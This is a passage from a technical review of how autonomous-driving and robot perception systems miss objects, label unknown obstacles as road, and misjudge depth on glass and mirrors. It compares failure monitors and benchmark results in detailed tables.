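They acknowledge that assuming independence is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector is likely to keep missing after the first miss. Suppose the 5.2% miss rate came entirely from one car in nineteen that the detector never recognises. The chance of 14 misses would then be 5.2%, more than 4,000 times higher than if misses were independent. Both detectors would have the same miss rate per frame, so a test on separate images couldn't distinguish them.

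At higher speeds, a shorter gap in detection can be enough to cause a collision. In highway tests reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object.

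Engineers can look for misses by comparing detections across frames. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) extends a standard tracker to handle persistent misses. *PerceMon* (2021) describes a monitor that checks consistency rules, such as one requiring that a confidently detected object away from the image's edge was also present in the previous frame. *Failing to Learn* (2017) treats any object that the tracker predicts but the detector does not report as a possible miss, and trains a classifier to pick out the real ones. All three approaches work best when the detector loses an object intermittently. If the detector has never reported a stopped car, there is no track to continue and no inconsistency to find.

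### Alarms that learn from past misses

Rahman and colleagues compared two ways to find the signs their detector had missed. The first ran a separate classifier, with dropout left on, on the candidates the detector had rejected, and took low uncertainty as evidence that a candidate contained a sign. The second located areas where the detector's internal features were strongly active but it had reported nothing, then used a small network trained on known misses to classify whether each area contained a sign.

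Both alarms were set to find 80% of the misses. The table converts their reported precision, the share of alarms that were real, into false alarms for every 80 signs found.

| Belgian road images | False alarms, dropout uncertainty | False alarms, internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 197 | 9 |
| Simulated rain | 550 | 10 |
| Simulated fog | 809 | 25 |

Uncertainty therefore flagged missed signs, but with so many false alarms that the result would be hard to use. The 80% also overstates how many missed signs either alarm catches, because it leaves out signs that produced no rejected candidate or no area of strong activity.

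In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Yang, Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to find the cars a detector missed, using only the camera image. On KITTI, a set of driving images from a German city, the network found 88% of the missed cars, and 82% of its alarms were correct. However, the detector had learned from everyday photographs and found only 35% of the cars in KITTI. The new network had learned from KITTI, so much of its success may have come from acting as a second car detector with more suitable training.

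### Knowledge-guided failure prediction

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, present a monitor that judges whether a YOLOv8 detector has missed any person in an image. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a foundation model that learned from images without labels:

1. Run YOLOv8 and take its internal features at three resolutions, which suit small, medium and large objects.
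2. Run DINO on the same image and take the 768 numbers that summarise the whole scene.
3. Combine the YOLOv8 features in a small network that also uses the DINO summary.
4. Convert the combined features and the DINO summary into two lists of 64 numbers, and compute the cosine of the angle between them.
5. Accept the image if the cosine is above a threshold, and reject it otherwise.

The researchers left YOLOv8 and DINO unchanged and trained only the parts that connect them. Training brings the two lists closer together when YOLOv8 has found every person and pushes them apart when it has missed at least one. Two random lists of this length are almost at right angles, so they expect an image that confuses either network to give a low cosine between the lists and be rejected.

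The monitor's threshold was set to reject 5% of the COCO validation images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. Recall is the share of people that YOLOv8 detected in the images the monitor accepted. Three other monitors, GRAM, KNN and ViM, each use a different measure of how far YOLOv8's features depart from those of images in which it found everyone.

| Monitor | COCO | COCO-O, weather | COCO-O, average of six shifts |
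|---|---|---|---|
| None, every image accepted | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Knowledge-guided | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |

The other three monitors barely improved on accepting every COCO image. A crowded street in which the detector overlooks someone may not be an unusual image for the detector. The three monitors were also at a disadvantage because they had no examples of misses to learn from. A network that had the same examples but used only the DINO summary reached 69.1%, so the combination of features matters. The angle matters less, since replacing it with an ordinary classifier lowered recall only to 83.7%.

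The reported 56.6% reduction in overlooked people is the relative fall in the miss rate, from 35.7% of people in all images to 15.5% of people in accepted images. Recall among accepted images doesn't measure the share of misses caught, which is the share of the original misses that were in rejected images.

Their figures do set a lower limit on that number. The COCO test set contains 10,777 people, of whom YOLOv8 found about 6,930 and missed 3,847. The accepted images contain at most 6,930 detected people. Recall on those images is 84.5%, so they contain at most 8,201 people in total and at most 1,271 misses. The rejected images must therefore contain at least 2,576 misses, or 67% of all misses, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

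In the weather images, the same calculation guarantees only 22%. The threshold came from ordinary photographs, so the false-alarm rate on the weather images may also differ from 5%. Across the six shifts, YOLOv8 still missed an average of about two-thirds of the people in images that the monitor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results contradict this.

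The monitor also rejects whole images, so its output would indicate to a planner that the detector may have missed someone, but not where that person is. Running DINO alongside the detector adds considerable computation.

### TRIM and other activation-based monitors

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) extend a monitor for lidar detectors to use a sequence of frames. They reason that misses often develop gradually, for example as a pedestrian passes behind a parked van, so a sequence may reveal more than a single frame.

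TRIM reads the internal activations of CenterPoint, a lidar detector, without changing it. For each channel in the chosen layers, TRIM computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network uses these statistics from four frames spanning 1.5 seconds to estimate the chance that the detector has missed something in the latest frame. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side.

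On 6,019 nuScenes test frames, 15% of which were error frames, TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 when it used a single frame, so the added frames helped only slightly. The table shows the false alarms raised by the best version. Its last column follows from the other two and the number of error frames.

| Share of error frames caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
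|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

A vehicle could not brake at every such alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues propose TRIM as a lightweight supplement to other evidence, since its final network runs in only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Another monitor raised an alarm when the highest box score in the frame was low. Its AUROC was 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes it more likely that at least one scores very high. Averaging over four frames lowered the AUROC to 0.423.

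Box scores may still contain some information about misses despite this result. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) trained two monitors to predict whether a frame contained a missed vehicle or person. One used the confidence scores of camera detectors, and the other, also called LFA, used features from several of the detectors' layers. The table gives the monitors' AUROC with two detectors on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of driving images.

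| Images and detector | Confidence scores | LFA |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.716 |

A network trained on past misses can use patterns in the scores that the highest score alone doesn't show. On the more varied images, internal features added little to these patterns. With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA caught 97% of the error frames, but its AUROC of 0.716 implies a false-alarm rate of at least 26% at that setting, because a lower rate would require a higher AUROC.

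Another approach predicts misses from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast, rather than from the detector itself. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied it to the stopped-car scenario. Two standard classifiers were no better than random alarms at finding frames with missed objects. The paper's own monitor, built from readable rules, seldom raised a false alarm but caught none of the hazardous misses, of which the test contained only about ten.

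### Whether the monitor shares the detector's blind spots

A monitor that learns from recorded misses may fail on the same objects as the detector. One reason is that a miss enters the training data only if an annotator marked the object, so a fallen crate outside the labelled classes counts as empty road for both the detector and the monitor. Keser and Knoll also found that some of LFA's apparent false alarms came from frames with real vehicles that annotators had not marked.

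Another reason is that a monitor that reads the detector's features can't recover information those features have lost. Miller and colleagues are more hopeful. They found that Faster R-CNN's first stage had proposed every object that its classifier later labeled as background, and they suggest using the first-stage scores as a warning. But that finding follows partly from how they define such misses, and being one of 1,000 candidates is weak evidence that an object is there.

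A foundation model is trained on different data from the detector, so it may have different weaknesses. That is the best argument for the knowledge-guided design. However, a single summary of the whole image may omit a small, distant pedestrian.

Tests on new data give mixed results. Rahman and colleagues trained their sign alarm on Belgian roads. On German roads, 91% of its alarms were still correct when it caught 80% of the misses. Yang and colleagues' network did worse. Adding its predictions raised the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 40 points on KITTI, but by only 8 on nuScenes and 5 on images from a video game. These data sets differ from KITTI in many ways, so the smaller gains can't be attributed to shared blind spots alone. A more direct test would withhold one kind of miss, such as people in wheelchairs, from the monitor's training and count how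 many of those misses it then catches.

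## Unknown obstacles labelled as road

A segmenter must label every pixel, whereas a detector can leave an object out of its output. The pixels of a crate on the road therefore always get a class and a confidence score that a monitor can check, but the class must be wrong if no training class fits. Many road segmenters are trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with 19 classes such as road, person and car, and none for crates or deer. The network must still divide its probability among those 19. If the crate is as grey as the asphalt, as in the earlier example, the network may label it road with a confidence of 0.97. The planner then treats the space as free, and the monitor raises no alarm.

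Researchers test for this failure by giving every pixel an anomaly score, which should be high on unknown objects and low elsewhere. The simplest score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, so the crate's pixels would score 0.03. These tests don't measure errors on familiar classes, but every pixel a method should flag does have a wrong label.

### Three benchmarks

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two tasks. In anomaly segmentation, a method must flag objects outside the training classes anywhere in the image. In obstacle segmentation, it must flag anything on the road that is not drivable surface, whatever its class, and pixels beyond the road are not scored.

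The 2016 dataset LostAndFound contains German street scenes with objects lying on the road, recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes. It also counts children and bicycles as obstacles. Cityscapes has classes for both, so later tests usually remove those images. Fishyscapes relabels part of LostAndFound so that unknown objects count anywhere in the image, and adds synthetic images.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has a set of images for each task. RoadAnomaly21 consists of web photographs of animals, unusual vehicles and other objects. RoadObstacle21 mostly shows objects, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, that the researchers placed on roads in Switzerland and Germany. Some of these roads are gravel or brick, and some are cracked or wet. The researchers keep the test labels private and score submissions themselves, which makes it harder to tune a method to those labels.

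| Test set | Images | Unknown objects | Kinds of object | Where they count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, filtered | 1,043 | 1,709 | 7 | On the road |
| Fishyscapes, validation images from LostAndFound | 100 or 373 | 165 | 7 | Anywhere |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 | 26 | Anywhere |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 388 | 31 | On the road |

SegmentMeIfYouCan gives both figures for the Fishyscapes images, one in its text and one in a table. An object counts once for every image it appears in, and many LostAndFound images are nearly identical frames from the same video, so that set is less varied than its size suggests.

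### The 2021 results on RoadObstacle21

The benchmark's main pixel measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to obstacles, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the method flags. A perfect method scores 100, while guessing scores about 0.3 because only about 0.3% of road-area pixels belong to obstacles.

The benchmark also counts whole obstacles. It measures each obstacle's overlap with the flagged regions touching it, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. At the loosest setting, an obstacle counts as found if this overlap exceeds 0.25, so a missed obstacle may still have a few flagged pixels. For each method, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that worked best on the test labels, which a vehicle would not have. They also discarded flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels.

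| Method | Precision-recall area | FPR95 | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False regions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 16.6% | 255 | 4.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.7 | 50.6% | 351 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble | 1.1 | 77.2% | 335 | 11.5 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6 | 47.1% | 79 | 1.8 |
| Entropy training | 85.1 | 0.8% | 136 | 0.5 |

The three uncertainty scores from earlier sections missed 66% to 90% of the obstacles while raising several false alarms per image. Road inpainting replaces patches of the image with synthetic road and compares the result with the original. It missed the fewest obstacles of any method, although entropy training did far better on the pixel measures and raised fewer false alarms.

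The low scores of dropout and the ensemble are weak evidence against those methods in general. The appendix describes the ensemble members as sharing an architecture and differing in their starting weights, but doesn't give their number, architecture or accuracy. Because the anomaly score was the disagreement between members (zero for the flat crate in the earlier example), the test did not measure how well averaging their softmax outputs would work.

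Dropout ran on a weaker network than maximum softmax did, with an average overlap between predicted and true regions on Cityscapes of 80.3%, compared with 90.3%. Dropout still beat maximum softmax on the filtered LostAndFound images, 36.2 to 30.1, so its collapse on RoadObstacle21 probably has to do with the varied road surfaces. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, suggest that dropout and some other methods may respond more to unfamiliar roads than to unfamiliar objects.

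The ensemble did badly on all four sets of images, so road surfaces alone can't explain its poor results. Without the 50-pixel filter, it flagged more than 1,100 false regions per image on RoadObstacle21. A fair comparison would need a documented ensemble of the networks used in the softmax test.

### Training for high entropy on outliers

Entropy training starts from an ordinary segmenter and continues its training on two kinds of image. Cityscapes images keep the usual cross-entropy loss. The other images are outliers, everyday photographs from COCO that show none of the Cityscapes classes. On each outlier pixel, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of all *S* known classes:

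$$L_{\text{out}}=-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\ln p_s$$

The total loss is $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{known}}+\lambda L_{\text{out}}$, where λ sets the weight of the outliers. $L_{\text{out}}$ is lowest when all classes have the same probability, which is when entropy is highest. The outliers need no labels because the target is the same for every outlier pixel.

The earlier crate had probabilities of 0.97 for road, 0.02 for pavement and 0.01 for vehicle. If it appeared in an outlier image, its loss would be 2.85, compared with a minimum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities, so training would push the probabilities together. After training, the anomaly score is the softmax entropy divided by its largest possible value. This score is 0.14 for the original probabilities and 1 for three equal ones.

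The winning method in 2021 still computes its score from softmax probabilities. Its network has the same architecture as the one in the maximum softmax test and needs only one pass per image. Retraining lowered its Cityscapes accuracy from 90.3% to 89.3% and raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 15.7 to 85.1. A later evaluation by Chan and colleagues (2022) found lower areas, 10.0 for maximum softmax and 76.0 for entropy training, but a similar gap. The softmax output could therefore signal an unknown object once training rewarded low confidence on such objects.

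A monitor that uses this entropy still has to trade missed obstacles against false alarms. On LostAndFound, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut false regions from 8,068 to 135 but increased missed obstacles from 191 to 879. Chan and colleagues then trained a second classifier to discard false regions. At the 0.3 threshold, it cut false regions from 8,068 to 290 but increased missed obstacles from 191 to 308.

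### Does it find only outliers like those it learned from?

A network trained on chosen outliers may learn to recognise those outliers and little else. Chan and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the chosen images represent every possible anomaly.

The choice of outliers seems to matter. Another method in the 2021 benchmark, the void classifier, learned an extra class from the objects that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled. Its area under the precision-recall curve on RoadObstacle21 was only 9.2. Chan and colleagues conclude that COCO provides better outliers. But the void classifier also used a weaker network and a different training target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

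The RoadAnomaly21 results by kind of object are better evidence. The table gives them as areas under the precision-recall curve. Image resynthesis, which uses no outlier images, rebuilds the scene from the predicted labels and compares the result with the photograph to find where they differ.

| Method | Animals, 59 images | Vehicles, 23 images | Other objects, 11 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 25.2 | 30.2 | 26.1 |
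| Image resynthesis | 51.4 | 57.8 | 40.4 |
| Entropy training | 92.2 | 79.0 | 51.6 |

COCO contains many photographs of animals, and entropy training did best on animals. The other two methods did slightly worse on animals than on vehicles such as jet skis and rickshaws, so animals do not seem to be easy targets in general. This pattern supports the objection. But entropy training also roughly doubled the softmax score on the remaining objects, which include cones and tents, so some of what the network learned carries over. That group has only 11 images, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

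Networks may also miss familiar objects in the wrong place. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that pasting foreign objects into street scenes teaches a network to look for unusual textures. A traffic cone or a rubbish bin has an ordinary texture and is harmless at the roadside, but dangerous in the lane. They therefore made more than 6,000 training images by moving background objects from Cityscapes scenes onto the road. Adding these images to two other sets of artificial anomalies raised their method's area under the precision-recall curve from 92.1 to 94.1 on RoadAnomaly, a small older test set. The improvement is modest, perhaps because few objects in the test set are familiar ones out of place.

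### Why pixel measures hide small obstacles

Entropy training reached an FPR95 of 0.8% but still missed 35% of the obstacles. Part of this gap arises because the count of missed obstacles uses a stricter threshold than FPR95 does. Obstacle size also matters.

Pixel measures weight each obstacle by its area in the image. The obstacles in RoadObstacle21 range from 18 to 77,435 pixels. Suppose a test set had one obstacle of the largest size and 100 of the smallest. A method that flagged only the large one would find 98% of the obstacle pixels, more than the 95% that FPR95 requires, but miss 99% of the obstacles.

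Obstacles that look small in an image are often far away. A crate that fills 6,400 pixels at 10 metres fills 100 at 80 metres, because its area in the image shrinks with the square of the distance. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, even with no reaction delay. The car therefore has to recognise the crate while it fills few pixels and so has little effect on the pixel score.

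Chan and colleagues (2021) divided the obstacles into eight groups by size. The areas the methods flagged overlapped more with the true obstacles as size increased, and the methods flagged no pixels on many of the smallest ones. They also tried eight methods on another set of images with small obstacles. Many of these images were deliberately dark or blurred, to test systems that also use lidar. Each method missed more than 1,000 of the 1,203 obstacles.

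AUROC can mislead because road pixels far outnumber obstacle pixels. In the evaluation by Chan and colleagues (2022), maximum softmax had a high AUROC of 0.955 on RoadObstacle21, but it wrongly flagged 17.9% of road pixels when the threshold was set to find 95% of obstacle pixels (FPR95). With about 326 road pixels for every obstacle pixel, the method wrongly flags about 60 road pixels for each obstacle pixel it finds at that threshold. This is why its precision-recall area was only 10.0%.

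### Newer methods and bad weather

Pixel scores on the benchmark have improved greatly since 2021. Mu and colleagues list these results for RoadObstacle21, among others.

| Method | Year | Precision-recall area | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 2022 | 5.0 | 12.7% |
| RbA | 2023 | 91.8 | 0.5% |
| UNO | 2024 | 93.2 | 0.2% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 2024 | 95.3 | 0.07% |
| OoDDINO | 2025 | 94.5 | 0.05% |
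| LARAD | 2026 | 90.6 | 0.07% |

At an FPR95 of 0.07%, a method wrongly flags only about one road pixel for every four obstacle pixels it finds. PEBAL also trains on pasted objects, and its results show that outlier training does not guarantee success. LARAD still uses the maximum softmax probability, but only to direct a separate branch of the network to suspicious regions. When Mu and colleagues replaced this guide with a uniform map, FPR95 on RoadAnomaly rose from 4.0% to 5.6%.

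The list contains only pixel measures, so it doesn't show how many of the 388 obstacles the newer methods miss. Scores for the same method also vary between papers. *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision-recall area on RoadObstacle21 of 80.1 for UNO and 98.4 for RbA, which reverses their order in the table.

ClimaOoD tests how weather affects four methods, including RbA and UNO, using 1,200 synthetic images that contain 93 kinds of unknown object. A generative model produced the scenes in clear weather, rain, fog, snow, cloud and darkness, and the objects were added in a separate step. In bad conditions, FPR95 rose by only 0.4 to 2 percentage points. The paper's introduction reports a larger average rise, from 7.8% to 11.0%, but its detailed results don't support this. FPR95 differed much more between methods. On clear city streets, it was 6% for UNO and 23% for RbA.

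Real photographs suggest that conditions matter more than this. SegmentMeIfYouCan includes 85 extra images taken at night or in extreme weather, which the main results leave out. Entropy training's area under the precision-recall curve was 41.0 at night and 30.5 in snowstorms, compared with 94.8 on ordinary grey asphalt. The scenes and obstacles also differ between these groups, so darkness and weather may not explain the whole drop. Still, a generated image of a crate in fog may show the crate more clearly than a real camera would, which would make the ClimaOoD results too optimistic.

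### Unknown objects in lidar scans

Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) extended the test to lidar in *DriveOSS*. They recorded 52 driving sequences in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. Some contain unknown objects such as cardboard boxes, ladders and shopping carts. The networks assign each lidar point one of 19 known classes and were trained without examples of unknown objects.

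| Network and anomaly score | AUROC | FPR95 | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former, maximum softmax | 0.26 | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| P3Former, RbA | 0.90 | 45.9% | 3.5 |
| LCPS (lidar only), maximum softmax | 0.79 | 47.3% | 1.1 |
| LCPS (lidar only), RbA | 0.51 | 96.2% | 0.4 |
| Mask4Former3D, maximum softmax | 0.79 | 98.7% | 10.3 |
| LIDO | 0.92 | 32.7% | 4.4 |

P3Former's AUROC of 0.26 means the network was usually more confident about an unknown point than about a known one. A monitor that flagged the network's least confident points would do worse than one that flagged points at random.

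Mask4Former3D is a real example of a model with a respectable AUROC that still makes confident errors. Its area under the precision-recall curve was more than twice LIDO's, but it assigned such high confidence to some unknown points that finding 95% of all unknown points meant flagging nearly every normal point as well.

Replacing maximum softmax with entropy changed AUROC by less than 0.04 on every network. This suggests that the success of entropy training in 2021 came from the retraining rather than the switch to entropy. But the choice of score can also matter. RbA ("rejected by all") gives a high score to points that the network doesn't strongly assign to any known class. It raised P3Former's AUROC from 0.26 to 0.90 without retraining but lowered LCPS's from 0.79 to 0.51, so a score that works on one network may not work on another.

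Even LIDO, which scores each point by comparing its features with those of the known classes, is hard to use for flagging unknown obstacles. Yan and colleagues set its threshold to find 95% of the unknown points in validation scenes, then relabelled every flagged point in the test scenes as unknown. The average overlap between predicted and true regions for the known classes fell from 41% to 23%, because so many points from those classes lost their correct labels.

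Results on STU, an earlier lidar data set recorded in clear daytime conditions, are better. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) retrained LIDO, adding images from eight cameras as input. It limited how far the images could change each point's features, so that LIDO's scoring rule would still suit those features. FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 10.6%. REL, a lidar method that trains on artificial outliers, reached 11.6%, but its precision-recall area was only 10.7, compared with 35.7 for ReinSeg. An average STU scan contains about 45 unknown points. To find 95% of them, LIDO flags about 34,000 normal points per scan, and ReinSeg still flags about 10,500.

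## Wrong depth on glass, mirrors and blank surfaces

A depth network can badly misjudge the distance to an everyday surface such as a glass door or a mirror, even though it has no list of classes for an object to fall outside. Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues (2025), in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth*, point out that depth is ambiguous on such surfaces. For example, a pixel on a glass door shows both the door and the room behind it, but a robot about to drive through the doorway needs the distance to the glass.

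### How depth networks infer distance

A stereo network compares images from two cameras mounted side by side. It looks for each point of the left image in the right one and measures how many pixels the point has shifted. This shift, the disparity *d*, is larger for nearer points:

$$d=\frac{fB}{Z}$$

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras (the baseline), and *Z* is the distance to the point.

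A single-image network has no second view to match, so it learns from labelled images how appearance relates to distance. For example, it learns that a floor rises in the image as it recedes. *GIFT* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that mirrors and glass break these patterns because the camera may record a reflected scene, or a scene behind the glass, instead of the surface.

A self-supervised network also works from one image at run time, but it trains without distance labels, using a second view from another camera or a neighbouring video frame. The predicted distances determine where each pixel should appear in that view, and the loss measures how much the pixel's colour differs from the colour there. The network therefore learns whichever distances make the two views match.

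All three kinds of network tend to estimate the depth of the room behind clean glass instead of the depth of the glass. A stereo network matches the room's texture, a network trained to reconstruct a second view does so best with the room's distances, and a single-image network recognises the room's objects. If the pane also reflects light, the reflected scene mixes with the room behind it, which can make stereo matches ambiguous, as *When Depth Lies* (2026) explains.

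### The mirror and the blank wall

Suppose a robot faces a flat mirror 2 metres away, and a chair stands 3 metres in front of the mirror, behind the robot and slightly to one side. The chair's reflection appears 3 metres behind the glass, 5 metres from the robot. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 metres, *fB* is 84, so the reflection's disparity is 84/5 = 16.8 pixels. The mirror's surface would have a disparity of 84/2 = 42 pixels.

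Both cameras see the same chair, so the match at 16.8 pixels is excellent. At 42 pixels, the network would compare the chair with a patch 25.2 pixels away from the one that matches. A confidence score based on match quality will therefore be high for the wrong distance and low for the correct one.

Extra views only add to the agreement on the wrong depth. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a flat mirror and the opening it imitates produce the same images under every camera motion, unless the camera's own side of the scene provides a clue, such as the robot's reflection. Self-supervised training rewards the same match between views, so it teaches the network to predict 5 metres. Even lidar may measure 5 metres, because its beam travels 2 metres to the mirror and 3 metres on to the chair, then returns the same way.

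The safety filter from the earlier wall example, which requires at least 1 metre of clearance, would compute a margin of 4 metres instead of 1 and allow the robot to approach the mirror at 2 metres per second instead of 0.5.

A blank wall causes a different failure. If the wall is evenly white, a patch of it might match equally well at every disparity from 28 to 84 pixels, which correspond to distances from 3 metres down to 1 metre.

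| Surface 2 metres away | Disparities that match well | Distance they imply | Warning from the matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured wall | 42 | 2 m | None needed |
| Mirror | 16.8 | 5 m | None |
| Blank wall | 28 to 84 | 1 to 3 m | No clear best match |

A stereo network that compares the quality of all these matches can report high uncertainty when none is clearly best. But a network may instead fill in the wall from its edges and surroundings and output a single disparity without any warning. Self-supervised training doesn't correct such guesses, because the loss on a blank wall is nearly the same over a wide range of predicted distances. A single-image network also has to rely on the edges and surroundings, and its uncertainty estimate reveals the error only if the network has learned to assign high uncertainty to blank areas.

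### Learned variance and wrong labels

The first section described how Kendall and Gal's network learns to predict a variance along with each distance. For one pixel with label *y*, predicted distance $\hat y$ and predicted variance σ², the loss is

$$L=\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

For a given error, this loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. But the loss measures that error against the label, which may be wrong.

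Suppose the training images contain mirrors that are 2 metres away but labelled as 5 metres away, and the network's predictions are within 0.1 metres of the labels. Training then pushes σ towards 0.1 metres, where the loss is −1.80, although the true error is about 3 metres, or 30 standard deviations. If the labels had been correct, the same prediction and σ would have had a loss of about 448. The network could have reduced that to 1.60 by raising σ to 3 metres, or further by learning the correct distance.

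Such labels arise because depth sensors have trouble with the same surfaces. Wen, Zuo and colleagues explain in *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (2025) that light from lidar and from structured-light cameras, which project a pattern onto the scene, passes through transparent surfaces without reflecting enough back. The sensor may then return no reading, or the distance to something behind the glass. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) shows depth-camera images with large holes at glass walls, windows, mirrors and aquarium tunnels.

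Pixels without a depth label add nothing to the training loss, so the variance the network predicts there depends on what it has learned from other pixels. Test sets can lack the same labels. *WideDepth* (2026), a benchmark for wide-angle cameras, masks out transparent and reflective surfaces because its lidar could not measure them accurately. An alarm threshold chosen on such data has not been tested on glass.

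At run time, a false reading from a depth camera is harder to spot than a missing one, which at least shows that something is wrong. *MIR-Depth* (2026) compares networks that repair depth-camera readings of transparent objects. PSD changed almost none of the non-empty readings by more than a millimetre, and BP-Net repaired only 0.8% of the outliers. The paper's own network changed 72% of the non-empty readings and reduced the error at 65%.

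### How often the distance is wrong

Measuring errors on glass requires true distances, which ordinary sensors can't supply. *Booster* (2023), a set of 606 high-resolution indoor images, obtained them by painting the transparent and mirror surfaces and then measuring them with projected patterns. Zama Ramirez and colleagues used Booster for a 2025 competition with separate tracks for stereo and single-image networks. The table shows the share of pixels with an error above each track's strictest limit, which was 2 pixels of disparity for stereo and about 5% of the distance for single images.

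| Network | Transparent and mirror surfaces | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo, best entry on transparent and mirror surfaces | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Stereo, best entry over all pixels | 52.3% | 13.6% |
| Single-image, winning entry | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Single-image, older baseline (ZoeDepth) | 54.8% | 39.8% |

The stereo entry with the fewest errors over all pixels made more errors on transparent and mirror surfaces than any of the other three. Its average error was 18.5 pixels on those surfaces, compared with 1.3 elsewhere.

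The winning single-image network did slightly better on transparent and mirror surfaces than on others. One likely reason is that such a network can learn to recognise a mirror by its frame, whereas a stereo network must also reject a strong match at the wrong distance. The two tracks use different limits, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The organisers also fitted each single-image prediction's scale and offset to the true depth before scoring, which a robot could not do. In their example images, the single-image entries still made errors on mirrors and water.

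Stereo networks can improve too. *PromptStereo* (2026) reports that FoundationStereo, a large general-purpose stereo network, still performs poorly on reflective and transparent surfaces, while the paper's own network gives reasonable distances even on large mirrors. The TRICKY challenges cover single-image depth on the same kinds of surface, but few teams finish them. Ramirez lists six final entries from more than 50 registrations in *TRICKY 2024 Challenge on Monocular Depth*, and only two from 50 in *TRICKY 2025 Challenge on Monocular Depth* (2025).

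Karim and colleagues tested twelve depth foundation models on real mirrors. They report the share of 123 photographs in which a model placed the surface behind the glass, and the share of 1,433 mirror regions in indoor videos where it placed the surface more than 10% too near or too far.

| Network | Behind the glass | More than 10% off |
|---|---|---|
| UniDepth V2 | 19.5% | 21.8% |
| MoGe-3 | 23.6% | 19.4% |
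| Depth Anything V2, large | 27.6% | 23.6% |
| Depth Pro | 28.5% | 31.3% |
| Depth Anything 3, large | 42.3% | 33.4% |
| Metric3D, large | 32.5% | 74.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 36.9% | 35.3% |

The second column is the better guide to large errors, because a surface may lie only slightly behind the glass. Newer networks are not always better, as Depth Anything 3 did worse than its predecessor on both measures. Karim and colleagues call the errors in the second column "confidently wrong" only because the networks always give an answer. They did not check whether the networks' confidence scores were high.

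LayeredDepth, a benchmark by Wen and colleagues, tests depth perception on transparent objects using 1,500 photographs. Annotators marked which of several points was nearer instead of measuring distances. Ten networks had to order points on the frontmost surfaces. Depth Pro was the most accurate on pairs, ordering 87.4% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. For groups of four points, the best result was 70.4%, from Depth Anything V2.

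### Uncertainty on these surfaces

Work on uncertainty in depth networks began with ordinary scenes. In *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (2020), Poggi and colleagues made what they believed was the first broad comparison of uncertainty methods for self-supervised single-image networks. They found that modelling uncertainty could also make the estimated distances more accurate.

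Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trust It or Not*, compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on MASt3R, a network that predicts a three-dimensional position for every pixel from two images. Their method, Trust3R, adds a small output that predicts a probability distribution for each point. Its training loss penalises high predicted evidence where the error is large. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty and the points' true errors.

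| Method | ScanNet++, indoor | TUM, indoor | KITTI, outdoor | Time per image pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 16 passes | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 1,226 ms |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 317 ms |
| MASt3R's own confidence | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 49 ms |
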